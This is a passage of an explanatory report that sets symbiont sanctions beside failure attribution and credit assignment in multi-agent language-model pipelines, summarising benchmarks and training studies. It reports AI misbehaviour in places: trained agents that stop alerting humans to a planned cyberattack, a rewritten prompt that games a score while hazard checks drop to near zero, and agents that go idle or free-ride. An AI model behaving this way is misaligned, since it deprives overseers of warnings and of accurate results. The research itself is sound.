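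Evidence that discrimination has drawbacks for hosts comes mainly from comparisons between species. Steidinger and Bever point out that fig species with strong sanctions have floral traits that limit their maximum number of seeds. *Acacia* species that are better at promoting ants that defend them put more resources into nectar. Plants that can cut the carbon supply to unhelpful mycorrhizal fungi gain less from helpful ones. But species differ in many ways, so something other than discrimination could explain any of these patterns.

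*Standing genetic variation in host preference for mutualist microbial symbionts* instead compares hosts within a population. It found genetic differences in how well hosts avoid an exploitative partner, and no loss of fitness in those that were better at it, though it could have missed a small one. The study also concerns the ability to prefer one partner over another, so it doesn't show how much fitness a host would lose by treating two occupants of the same module differently.

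## Finding which part of an AI pipeline caused a failure

A plant that responds only to a nodule's total nitrogen cannot distinguish which of the two strains inside supplied too little. Developers have a similar problem when several AI models work on one task. In a multi-model pipeline, a planner might divide up a question, a searcher look up facts, a coder write and run a calculation, and a checker approve the answer or send it back. Researchers call each component an agent, even if all the components run on the same language model, and call each of an agent's actions a step.

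Suppose a user asks how much a company's revenue grew in 2025 and gets a wrong answer. The planner may have specified the wrong year, the searcher may have copied the wrong figure, or the coder may have divided by the wrong number. Comparing the final answer with the correct one gives a fail in every case, so it doesn't show which component erred. With four components, there are 15 combinations in which at least one erred. A pass is also weak evidence that every component worked, because a later one may have repaired an earlier mistake. To find out what to fix, developers have to work back from the log of the run, a task known as failure attribution.

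### Which mistake counts

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error. Take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the rest of the run change accordingly. If *Z*(*τ*) is 1 when run *τ* fails and 0 when it succeeds, a mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽*ⁱ*,*ᵗ*⁾) = 0,

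where *τ*⁽*ⁱ*,*ᵗ*⁾ is the run after the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, the run remains recoverable until that component misses it.

The definitions can disagree about which part caused the failure. Suppose the company's revenue was 80 million in 2023, 100 million in 2024 and 110 million in 2025, so the correct answer for growth in 2025 is 10%.

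| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for revenue in 2024 and 2025 |
| 2 | Searcher | Returns 80 million for 2024 and 110 million for 2025 |
| 3 | Coder | Correctly calculates growth of 37.5% from these figures |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the answer without comparing the figures with their source, as its instructions require |

The searcher and the checker both made mistakes, and correcting either one could have saved the run. The searcher's mistake is the decisive error if that means the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure. But failure became inevitable only at step 4, because the checker could still have sent the figures back. The checker is therefore responsible if the decisive error is the one that made failure inevitable.

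If the pipeline had no checker, the searcher would be responsible under both definitions. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, adding a checker that never checks anything therefore shifts the blame for the searcher's mistakes to the checker. That helps a developer who wants to know whether the checker works, but if only the checker is fixed, the searcher will still confuse years.

Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the coder had also used the wrong formula, correcting only the searcher or only the coder would still give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition partly avoids this by assuming that later actions are adjusted to be correct, but real agents may repeat their mistakes. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most.

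One example is a puzzle about a missing character in a program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, a coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA, an attribution method, selected step 12 because correcting it helped most, while correcting step 8 or 9 would not have fully resolved the failure. The method needs a measure of partial failure, so it uses the similarity in meaning between a simulated answer and the correct one, which seems a poor guide when the answer is a single character.

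The inevitability definition has a gap too, because an agent can fail by stopping too soon. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by customer-service agents and searched for an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. They found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In the others, the goal was still reachable when the agent gave up, so they adopted the convention of labelling that point as the point of failure.

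### Accuracy since 2025

Zhang and colleagues created the first widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems, of which 126 are automatically assembled teams of agents and one is a hand-built system, Magentic-One. The logs from the assembled teams average about 9 steps, and the 58 from Magentic-One average about 52. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

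A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, while one that judged a single step at a time found the right step most often, 14.2% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts more than once, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Random guessing names the right agent in 29% of the short logs and 12% of the long ones.

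Newer methods do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake spreads through a run. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) select the steps that contributed to the final answer and show a model only those in detail. They tested this method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps.

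| Source | Logs | Correct answer supplied to the method? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Who&When | Average of both settings | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220 failed runs with full records | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Who&When, short / long | Yes | – | 44.8% / 20.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, short / long | No | 66.7% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 32.8% |
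| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Who&When | Yes | 64.7–69.6% | 44.6–46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | LongRCA | No | 51.6–52.3% | 21.8–23.6% |

The ranges cover different language models, and the figures from Wang and colleagues are averages over six models. Liao and colleagues' method identifies the correct step in 82 of 184 logs, and Luo and colleagues' does so in 86 at best, so both are wrong in more than half of the logs. The comparison does not show which method is better, because the difference is so small and only one of them was given the correct answer.

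Better language models account for some of the progress, but mostly on short logs. When Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each log with the simple 2025 instructions, it found the right step in 39.7% of the short logs but only two of the 58 long ones. With instructions that guided it through a causal argument, it found the right step in 17 of the long logs.

### Reading the log

Luo and colleagues ran the main log-reading methods on Who&When with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They measured how many tokens each method used. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

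| Method | Tokens per log | Right step | Tokens per correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 8,400 | 17.4% | 48,000 |
| One step at a time | 111,100 | 28.8% | 386,000 |
| Binary search | 14,700 | 7.1% | 208,000 |
| Dependency graph (DCFA) | 107,100 | 37.5% | 285,000 |
| Selected steps (CoLFA) | 6,900 | 44.6% | 16,000 |

A model that reads the whole log can compare all the agents, but it tends to miss the exact step when the log is long. Still, in the 2025 tests on long logs, Zhang and colleagues found that its choice was within five steps of the experts' choice 43% of the time, compared with 34% for judging one step at a time. Reading the whole log may therefore be enough if a person will inspect the nearby steps anyway.

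Judging one step at a time helps the model focus on detail, but the model has to judge each step before seeing what happens next. It stops at the first step it considers mistaken, so it can blame an error that a later agent corrected. This method also takes more computation because the model rereads much of the log at every step. It may lose its advantage in finding the faulty step when the records are fuller. Chen and colleagues found the right step in 16.7% of runs by judging one step at a time and in 28.1% by having the model read the whole log at once, perhaps because the repeated inputs had become too long for the model.

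In a binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. After one wrong choice, the search can no longer find the step with the error. A log of 64 steps requires six choices, so a model that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time would find that step in 26% of logs (0.8⁶).

### Tracing dependencies between steps

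A log lists steps in the order they happened, but a step may depend on something another agent did much earlier. A dependency graph connects such steps. To build one, DCFA uses a model to list possible mistakes, then connects an earlier step to a later one if the model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. After choosing a step that likely caused the failure, DCFA follows the connections in both directions and estimates how much each correction would improve the answer.

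Wang and colleagues report that the full method takes about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per log, far fewer tokens than the 107,100 in Luo and colleagues' test. Most of the benefit comes from the first stage. Without the search along the connections, DCFA took 32 seconds and found the right step in 30.1% of cases, averaged over the short and long logs. Adding the search raised accuracy to 32.7%.

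Liao and colleagues work backwards from the step where the failure becomes visible. A model marks where an error enters, which steps pass it on and whether any step corrects it. In the revenue example, the coder's 37.5% is wrong only because the coder received the wrong figure, so the coder passes the error on without causing it. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. When the researchers removed the part that traces how errors spread, accuracy on the long logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

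Both methods use a model to infer what caused what, so a wrong or missing connection can lead them to the wrong step. They may also miss failures that their graphs do not represent. Liao and colleagues suggest this is one reason their method identified the right agent less often on some of the longer logs.

Luo and colleagues reduce token use by connecting steps with fixed rules. The rules connect two steps if an agent hands over work from one to the other, or if an unusual number, name or quotation appears in both. Their method was correct on only six more logs than the best rival in the same test, but it used less than a third as many tokens. The model can choose only from the steps that the rules select, so the typical risk is that they leave out the faulty one.

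*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) goes further and generates no text. It scores each step from patterns in the log and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. Part of the score depends on a step's position in the run, which could be misleading in a system that tends to fail at a different stage.

### Running the task again with one step changed

All of these methods use the log to infer what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this inference cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. *VERSE* (2026), which re-ran recorded tasks, also reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than it identifies the failing step.

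The alternative is to restore the system to its state just before a suspect step, change the action and let the agents continue. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each correction with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action from the same point. They run each version five times and calculate

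repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

One study tested 13 language models on 62 failures by agents in a simulated online shop. Each model read the log of a failed run and proposed one replacement action. Grok 4.7 did best, with a repair of 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

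As a placebo, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the original action, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes.

In one run, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email or none at all. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email at step 43. Seven of these emails led to success in all five attempts and the other two in four, compared with one in five for the original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. This change never led to success, while repeating the original refund did so three times out of five, so the repair was −60 points. Two models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo.

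The same run could be repaired at step 34 or step 43. A successful replay shows where a change can fix the run, which may be well after the first mistake. To find the earliest decisive error, developers have to test earlier steps too.

Testing one correction this way takes ten partial runs, and a pipeline that sends real emails or refunds needs a safe copy of its surroundings. Chen and colleagues use a less demanding method that proposes up to three suspect steps, changes the input to each and watches only the next three steps. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct results in 220 runs. An improvement over three steps does not prove that the whole task would have succeeded, and the researchers claim only that the method tests a step's local responsibility.

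Replay can also mislead if the restored system differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with fixed rules in place of a language model. At a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at a rate of 20%, 20 of the 24 did. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that as well, every continuation matched. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but nobody has measured whether they would with a language model in control.

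### Incomplete logs and disputed labels

Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. If the searcher in the revenue example returned a figure for 2023, such a log may not show whether the searcher misread the request or the planner asked for 2023. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

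Researchers tested how the information recorded about a run affects accuracy by removing some of it from their own records, which include each agent's instructions and inputs as well as the design of the system. When a model read the full record at once, it named the right agent in 62% of runs and the right step in 28%. With only the agents' outputs, it named the right agent in 51% and the right step in 16%. Recording inputs improved accuracy more than replay did, and it requires no extra runs.

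Human experts find the task difficult too. The three who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per log, and were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agreement between experts before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined part of Who&When and found 14 cases with uncertain labels.

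Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, involving different steps and agents, because there is often more than one correct way to do a task. A method that chooses a defensible step other than the labeled one counts as wrong, so part of the gap between today's scores and 100% comes from the labels rather than the methods.

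Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting an error at a known step, but planted errors may be easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined runs from a text-game agent in the collection Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. Models trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

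On another collection, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. But the classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Developers diagnosing real failures should give more weight to results on natural errors.

Labels on natural failures can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step matched the labels 67–96% of the time in their tests, because the labels tended to fall there. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. A method's score is informative only if it is clearly higher than the score of such a rule on the same logs.

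### Errors that a later component hides or repairs

An early mistake can stay hidden until the final answer. If a planner omits part of a question, for example, every later agent may still do its own job well. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in Magentic-One, where agents often explore and revise their plans before a failure becomes visible. Their method identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, where the method was least accurate.

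Repaired mistakes cause the opposite problem, because they are easy to see in the log but did not cause the failure. Suppose the checker noticed the wrong revenue figure and the searcher corrected it, but the coder then used the wrong formula. The searcher's mistake would still be in the log, so a method that stops at the first error would blame the searcher. Tracing whether the wrong figure reached the final answer would avoid this.

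A mistake that a later component repairs may still be worth fixing at its source, since the checker could miss it next time. Developers who study only failed runs will overlook many such mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an analysis of 150 runs in which checking failures were common even when the task succeeded. Testing the searcher's output separately would reveal its mistakes whether or not they are repaired later.

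Combining results from many runs offsets some of these errors. In the 2025 tests, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failures in Magentic-One, despite their poor accuracy on single logs. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many logs, but adding logs doesn't correct a consistent bias. A method that usually misses early errors and attributes failures to the later steps where those errors become visible will still undercount the planner's errors.

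## Dividing credit among AI components, and how far the comparison with hosts holds

A developer who finds the step that spoiled one run knows what to repair. Developers also need to know how much each component usually adds to the joint result, so that they can decide which ones to keep and how to train them. Researchers call the problem of estimating these contributions credit assignment.

### One reward for the whole team

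In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the team's score. An idle member then receives the same reward as the member that did the work, which can encourage free-riding, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) adds that a successful run may contain misleading reports and a failed run useful ones, so a shared reward can also reinforce harmful work and discourage good work. An operator who keeps or drops whole teams according to their success rate has the same problem.

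Over many attempts, however, a shared reward does carry some information about each member. In *s³* (2026), eight separate teams attempt each problem, and everything that a team's members write receives the same training signal, called the advantage:

*A* = (*R* − *R̄*)/*σ*,

where *R* is the team's reward, and *R̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Behaviour that successful and failed teams have in common cancels out, while behaviour that distinguishes them does not.

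Suppose a team succeeds 90% of the time when component A works and 60% of the time when it idles, and A idles in half of the attempts. The average success rate is 75%, which is 15 points below the rate when A works and 15 points above the rate when it idles. Training therefore favours A working, on average. But 60% of the attempts in which A idles still succeed, and each of those successes reinforces idling. In a large team, A's work might change the success rate by 3 points instead of 30, and measuring that difference equally well would take roughly 100 times as many attempts.

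### Why a penalty on everyone can restore effort

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Holmstrom (1982) studied free-riding by asking how to pay workers when nobody can observe their individual effort.

Suppose each of two workers can add 10 to a team's output through an effort that costs the worker 6. The effort is worthwhile, but if the workers split the output equally, each gets only 5 for making it and does better by slacking. No other split gives both workers a reason to make the effort. When output falls from 20 to 10, nobody knows who slacked, so each worker's pay has to fall by at least 6 to deter them both. Those cuts total 12, but the amount to share has fallen by only 10.

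Border (2004) proves the general result in *Moral hazard in teams*. If workers choose their effort freely and divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it makes the best effort levels an equilibrium (a situation in which no worker gains by changing only their own effort).

Paying the workers less than they produce solves this problem. In the example, each worker could receive 9 if output reaches 20 and nothing otherwise. A worker who slacks while the other works now saves 6 but loses 9. The penalty also applies to the worker who didn't slack, but neither worker is penalized if both work. Someone outside the team has to keep the forfeited money, because returning it to the workers would cancel the penalty. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships.

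The scheme has weaknesses. In the example, a worker who expects the other to slack should slack too, because neither can reach 20 alone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, notes that such schemes do not generally produce the best effort when workers dislike risk. For those workers, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low, can produce the best effort under a wider range of conditions than any other contract that pays out the whole output.

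Holmstrom's problem does not carry over directly to training, because a score is a number that the training procedure can copy. If each worker in the example received credit for the whole output, its effort would earn 10 and cost 6. A shared reward in AI training works this way, since every component gets the full score. A heavier penalty for failure would not help under the formula in *s³*, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Counting a failure as −10 instead of 0 would therefore give the same advantages. The main difficulty in training is thus noise, unless idling also benefits a component in some way.

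Holmstrom's theory applies more directly when a model can take its payoffs into account and has to give something up to help a teammate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this in a text game. A model can answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or accept a deduction of *k* from its payoff to find out which option is unsafe in a teammate's case. Finding out makes the team succeed, but with two agents it raises the model's own payoff only if the model's share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 + *k*. If *k* is 0.10, for example, the share must exceed 45%.

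Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always helped when it would raise its payoff by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. But Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff, although it always correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. Models therefore differ in whether they free-ride when doing so raises their payoff, and an operator cannot assume either behavior.

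### Removing one component, or trying every combination

An operator can measure a component's contribution by running the task without it. Suppose a pipeline has two models, A and B, and a simple default program replaces any model the operator removes.

| Models running | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A alone | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out credit, also called the difference reward, is the team's result minus its result without the component:

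*D*ᵢ = *v*(all) − *v*(all except *i*).

This gives A 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and B 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The credits add up to 0.7, although the two models together raise the success rate by only 0.5. A adds 0.1 on its own and B adds 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present. The total is too high because leave-one-out credits that 0.2 to each of them.

The Shapley value avoids counting it twice by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could join. If A joins first, it adds 0.1, and if it joins after B, it adds 0.3, so its value is 0.2. B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The values now add up to exactly 0.5. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the same average over two orders to divide rewards between two language-model agents. For *n* components, the formula is

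*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that excludes component *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in that group. An exact calculation needs the result of every possible combination, which means 4 combinations for two components and 1,024 for ten.

The better measure depends on the decision. If the operator is considering removing A, the relevant number is 0.3, because the success rate would fall by that much. The Shapley value is better for dividing a limited amount, such as a payment to two suppliers, because the shares never add up to more than the total.

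Leave-one-out can mislead when components duplicate each other. If a system succeeded 90% of the time with A alone, B alone or both, leave-one-out would give A and B zero credit each. An operator who removed both for that reason would reduce the success rate to 40%. The Shapley value would give each component 0.25.

Methods for dividing credit are older than language models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the Shapley value to 1953. According to *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Wolpert and Tumer proposed difference rewards in 2001, which replace one agent's action with a fixed default. A 2018 method called COMA compares an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken. Other methods from that period split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. But *Avalon-M1* (Zarov,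 Course and colleagues, 2026) points out that in later experiments with the video game StarCraft, agents trained on the team reward alone could match these methods.

None of these measures can correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows this for teams that pool their findings in one list. If the score is the fraction of all true findings that the list contains, adding any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, so a member that only guesses earns credit. The F1 score also penalizes false claims, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's probability of being true exceeds half the team's current score. At an F1 of 0.6, the threshold is 30%.

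Malenfant found a more extreme case when a program rewrote the instructions of the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's rate of checking for hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, so the agents could avoid it without checking. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%.

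### What happened when researchers trained teams

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that an agent can become idle during training. They used ReMA, a method in which one agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem, another carries out the steps, and both receive the team's reward. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid its latest message from the model and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but afterwards the second agent often just summarised the planner's text or left its message blank. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

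Another likely cause, besides the shared reward, is that ReMA divides the training signal by the number of turns. Each turn of a successful two-turn run therefore counts twice as much as each turn of a successful four-turn run. Zhang and colleagues argue that this favours short exchanges, which are easiest to achieve if one agent does little. They also write that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but their formula implies a larger one, so the bias should favour idling only when short runs tend to succeed. Even so, their experiments suggest that the division matters. Their full method, which reached 78.6%, removes the division, gives each message credit for its influence and rewards the agent for discarding its earlier work when that helps. Restoring the division lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks they checked, and so did removing the credit for influence.

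Li and colleagues tested leave-one-out credit more directly. A "thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "solver" gives the answer. The thinker's credit is the team's result minus the result the solver gets alone. The solver has no matching measure, because there would be no answer without a solver. Leave-one-out credit raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward in each of four language models. Across all the benchmarks, it beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. But the results varied widely. On a small set of competition problems, one model improved from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. Leave-one-out also required extra runs, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing.

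*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar method, SHARP, to a planner that hands out subtasks to workers. SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it removes one worker at a time to measure its contribution, and it credits the planner based on the workers' positive contributions. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 47.0% with a shared reward, 47.6% with individual credit for the planner only, 48.0% with individual credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. After training, only 13.0% of the workers improved the result, and 4.4% harmed it. Removing any one of the others made no difference, perhaps because it did nothing useful or because another worker had already found the same fact.

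Deleting a component has the further drawback of changing what the remaining components read, so the result reflects the value of having the component there at all, not the value of what it wrote. Chen and colleagues analyse this problem in *The Trace Is the State*. Their method, C3, keeps the component but replaces its message with an alternative that it might have written, lets the rest of the team finish, and compares the average results.

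The researchers tested C3 on a team made up of a "reasoner" that writes a plan and an "actor" that solves the problem. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained to predict each message's value without running any continuations reached 0.29. The team scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, compared with 74.5% when trained with a method that gives every message in a run the same score. Both figures are averages of five training runs with the same number of attempts per problem.

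| Method and team | Test | Shared reward | Individual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: planner and executor | MATH500 | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Li and colleagues: thinker and solver, same base model | MATH500 | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| *Who Deserves the Reward?*: planner and workers | MuSiQue | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Chen and colleagues: reasoner and actor | MATH500 | 74.5% | 82.8% |

Three of these four teams have only two agents, and individual credit is harder to measure in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for a team's opening message in half and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Noise increased somewhat, but the correlation fell mainly because the opening message made hardly any difference to the final result in the longest chain. An operator would need far more runs to measure such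 a small contribution.

Zarov and colleagues show that a larger team can improve without individual credit. They trained a model to act as a chief executive that hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Every agent received the same advantage. After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of runs early in training and almost 60% near the end, so there was no obvious sign that the specialists became idle.

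This shows that individual credit is not necessary, but it doesn't show whether individual credit would help, because the researchers did not train a comparable team with it. They used 16 attempts per task and large batches, which average out some of the noise, and they doubt that the approach alone would scale to hundreds of agents. Much of the teams' advantage came from using more computing. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the gain.

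Two other approaches fall between these extremes. The developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the main agent and left its helpers unchanged, partly because they could not tell which agent deserved the credit. *From Delegation to Coordination* starts from the team's reward but has a judge assess each helper's report, so that helpful reports are not penalized when the team fails and harmful ones are not rewarded when it succeeds.

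Individual credit can also do worse than a shared reward if it goes to the wrong agent. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking game in which only one chef, the supplier, can reach the ingredients. The two chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for intermediate steps. When the total reward on offer was the same but only the chef who performed each step received the credit, the supplier's useful deliveries fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game, and the team's return dropped to 0.4.

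### Where operators resemble hosts

Zarov and colleagues make one biological comparison. They compare their agents' shared weights to a gene pool, because training reinforces the roles that succeed. The parallels with figs and nodules below are this report's inferences from separate evidence on hosts and on AI teams, not findings of either field.

Dividing credit among AI components poses the same basic problem as dividing it among strains that share a nodule. A success rate of 90% could come from two useful components or from one excellent component and an idle one, just as a nodule's total nitrogen could have come from either strain or both.

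Separating the partners helps with both AI components and symbionts. Running B without A shows what A adds, and when a free-rider is alone in a nodule, no companion's nitrogen masks its lack of contribution. Rewarding whole teams can also work without separating their members, provided that the teams differ, because members that contribute then appear in successful teams more often. Similarly, fixing strains can gain from sanctions on whole nodules because free-riders often live alone. In the two-founder model, equal credit corresponds to an equal split of each shared nodule, and a free-rider then cannot spread unless it gains some extra benefit from not contributing. ReMA may have supplied such a benefit by favouring short exchanges.

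Finer measurement is useful only if it includes indirect contributions. In *Mimosa*, a single plant cell could direct its response at the right bacteria because it gets its ammonia directly from them. In an AI pipeline, much of a component's value can lie in what it supplies to other components. Judging each component by its most immediate results could therefore deprive the one the others depend on of resources.

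Neither a host nor an operator can enforce a service it does not measure. Zarov and colleagues tested whether their agents would alert a human when other agents were planning a cyberattack. The agents did so in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end, although they still refused to take part. The researchers suspect reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. In another scenario, about a falsified safety document, reporting fell and then largely recovered.

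### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a plant, an operator can read the log, return to an earlier step, swap one component and run the task again. In this respect, an operator is less like a fig tree than like the biologists who removed pollen from some wasps and compared their broods. Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast between teams that communicate through text and agents in a physical environment, where going back to a past decision is difficult or impossible. But logs can be incomplete, and whoever reads them often picks out the wrong step.

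The consequences for a poor partner also differ. A sanction does not make a bacterium better at fixing nitrogen, so it can improve service only if strains vary and pass on their differences. Training changes the component itself, so one that did no work may later contribute. Replacing a component is closer to natural selection, but the operator can choose a successor that has never been part of the team. A strain that starves in one nodule can also survive in others and return through the soil, whereas a discarded model returns only if someone reinstalls it.

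Holmstrom's penalty works only if each worker foresees the loss and decides to avoid it. Malenfant's results suggest that some language models respond to stated payoffs in this way without further training. A wasp cannot be expected to start carrying pollen in response to its host dropping unpollinated figs. A tree that drops a fig with two occupants resembles an employer who punishes the whole team, but dropping the fig affects future behaviour only through the offspring that die.

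Rewards also differ in that two strains in a nodule compete for a limited supply of food, so one's gain is the other's loss, whereas every component can receive a training score in full. The parallel is closer when an operator divides something limited, such as computing time or money.

Finally, the components may all be copies of one model. In Avalon-M1, training on one agent's actions changes the weights that all the agents use, so an idle copy cannot spread at the expense of a working one. The copies are more like the bacteroids of a single strain in a pea nodule, which work while their identical relatives reproduce. Copies can still become idle, because one set of weights can learn to behave differently under different instructions. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the planner and the executor shared weights, yet the executor stopped contributing. Replacing an idle copy with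 another would not help unless its instructions or training changed too. The comparison with competing strains fits better when a pipeline combines separate models from different developers and the operator keeps some at the expense of others.
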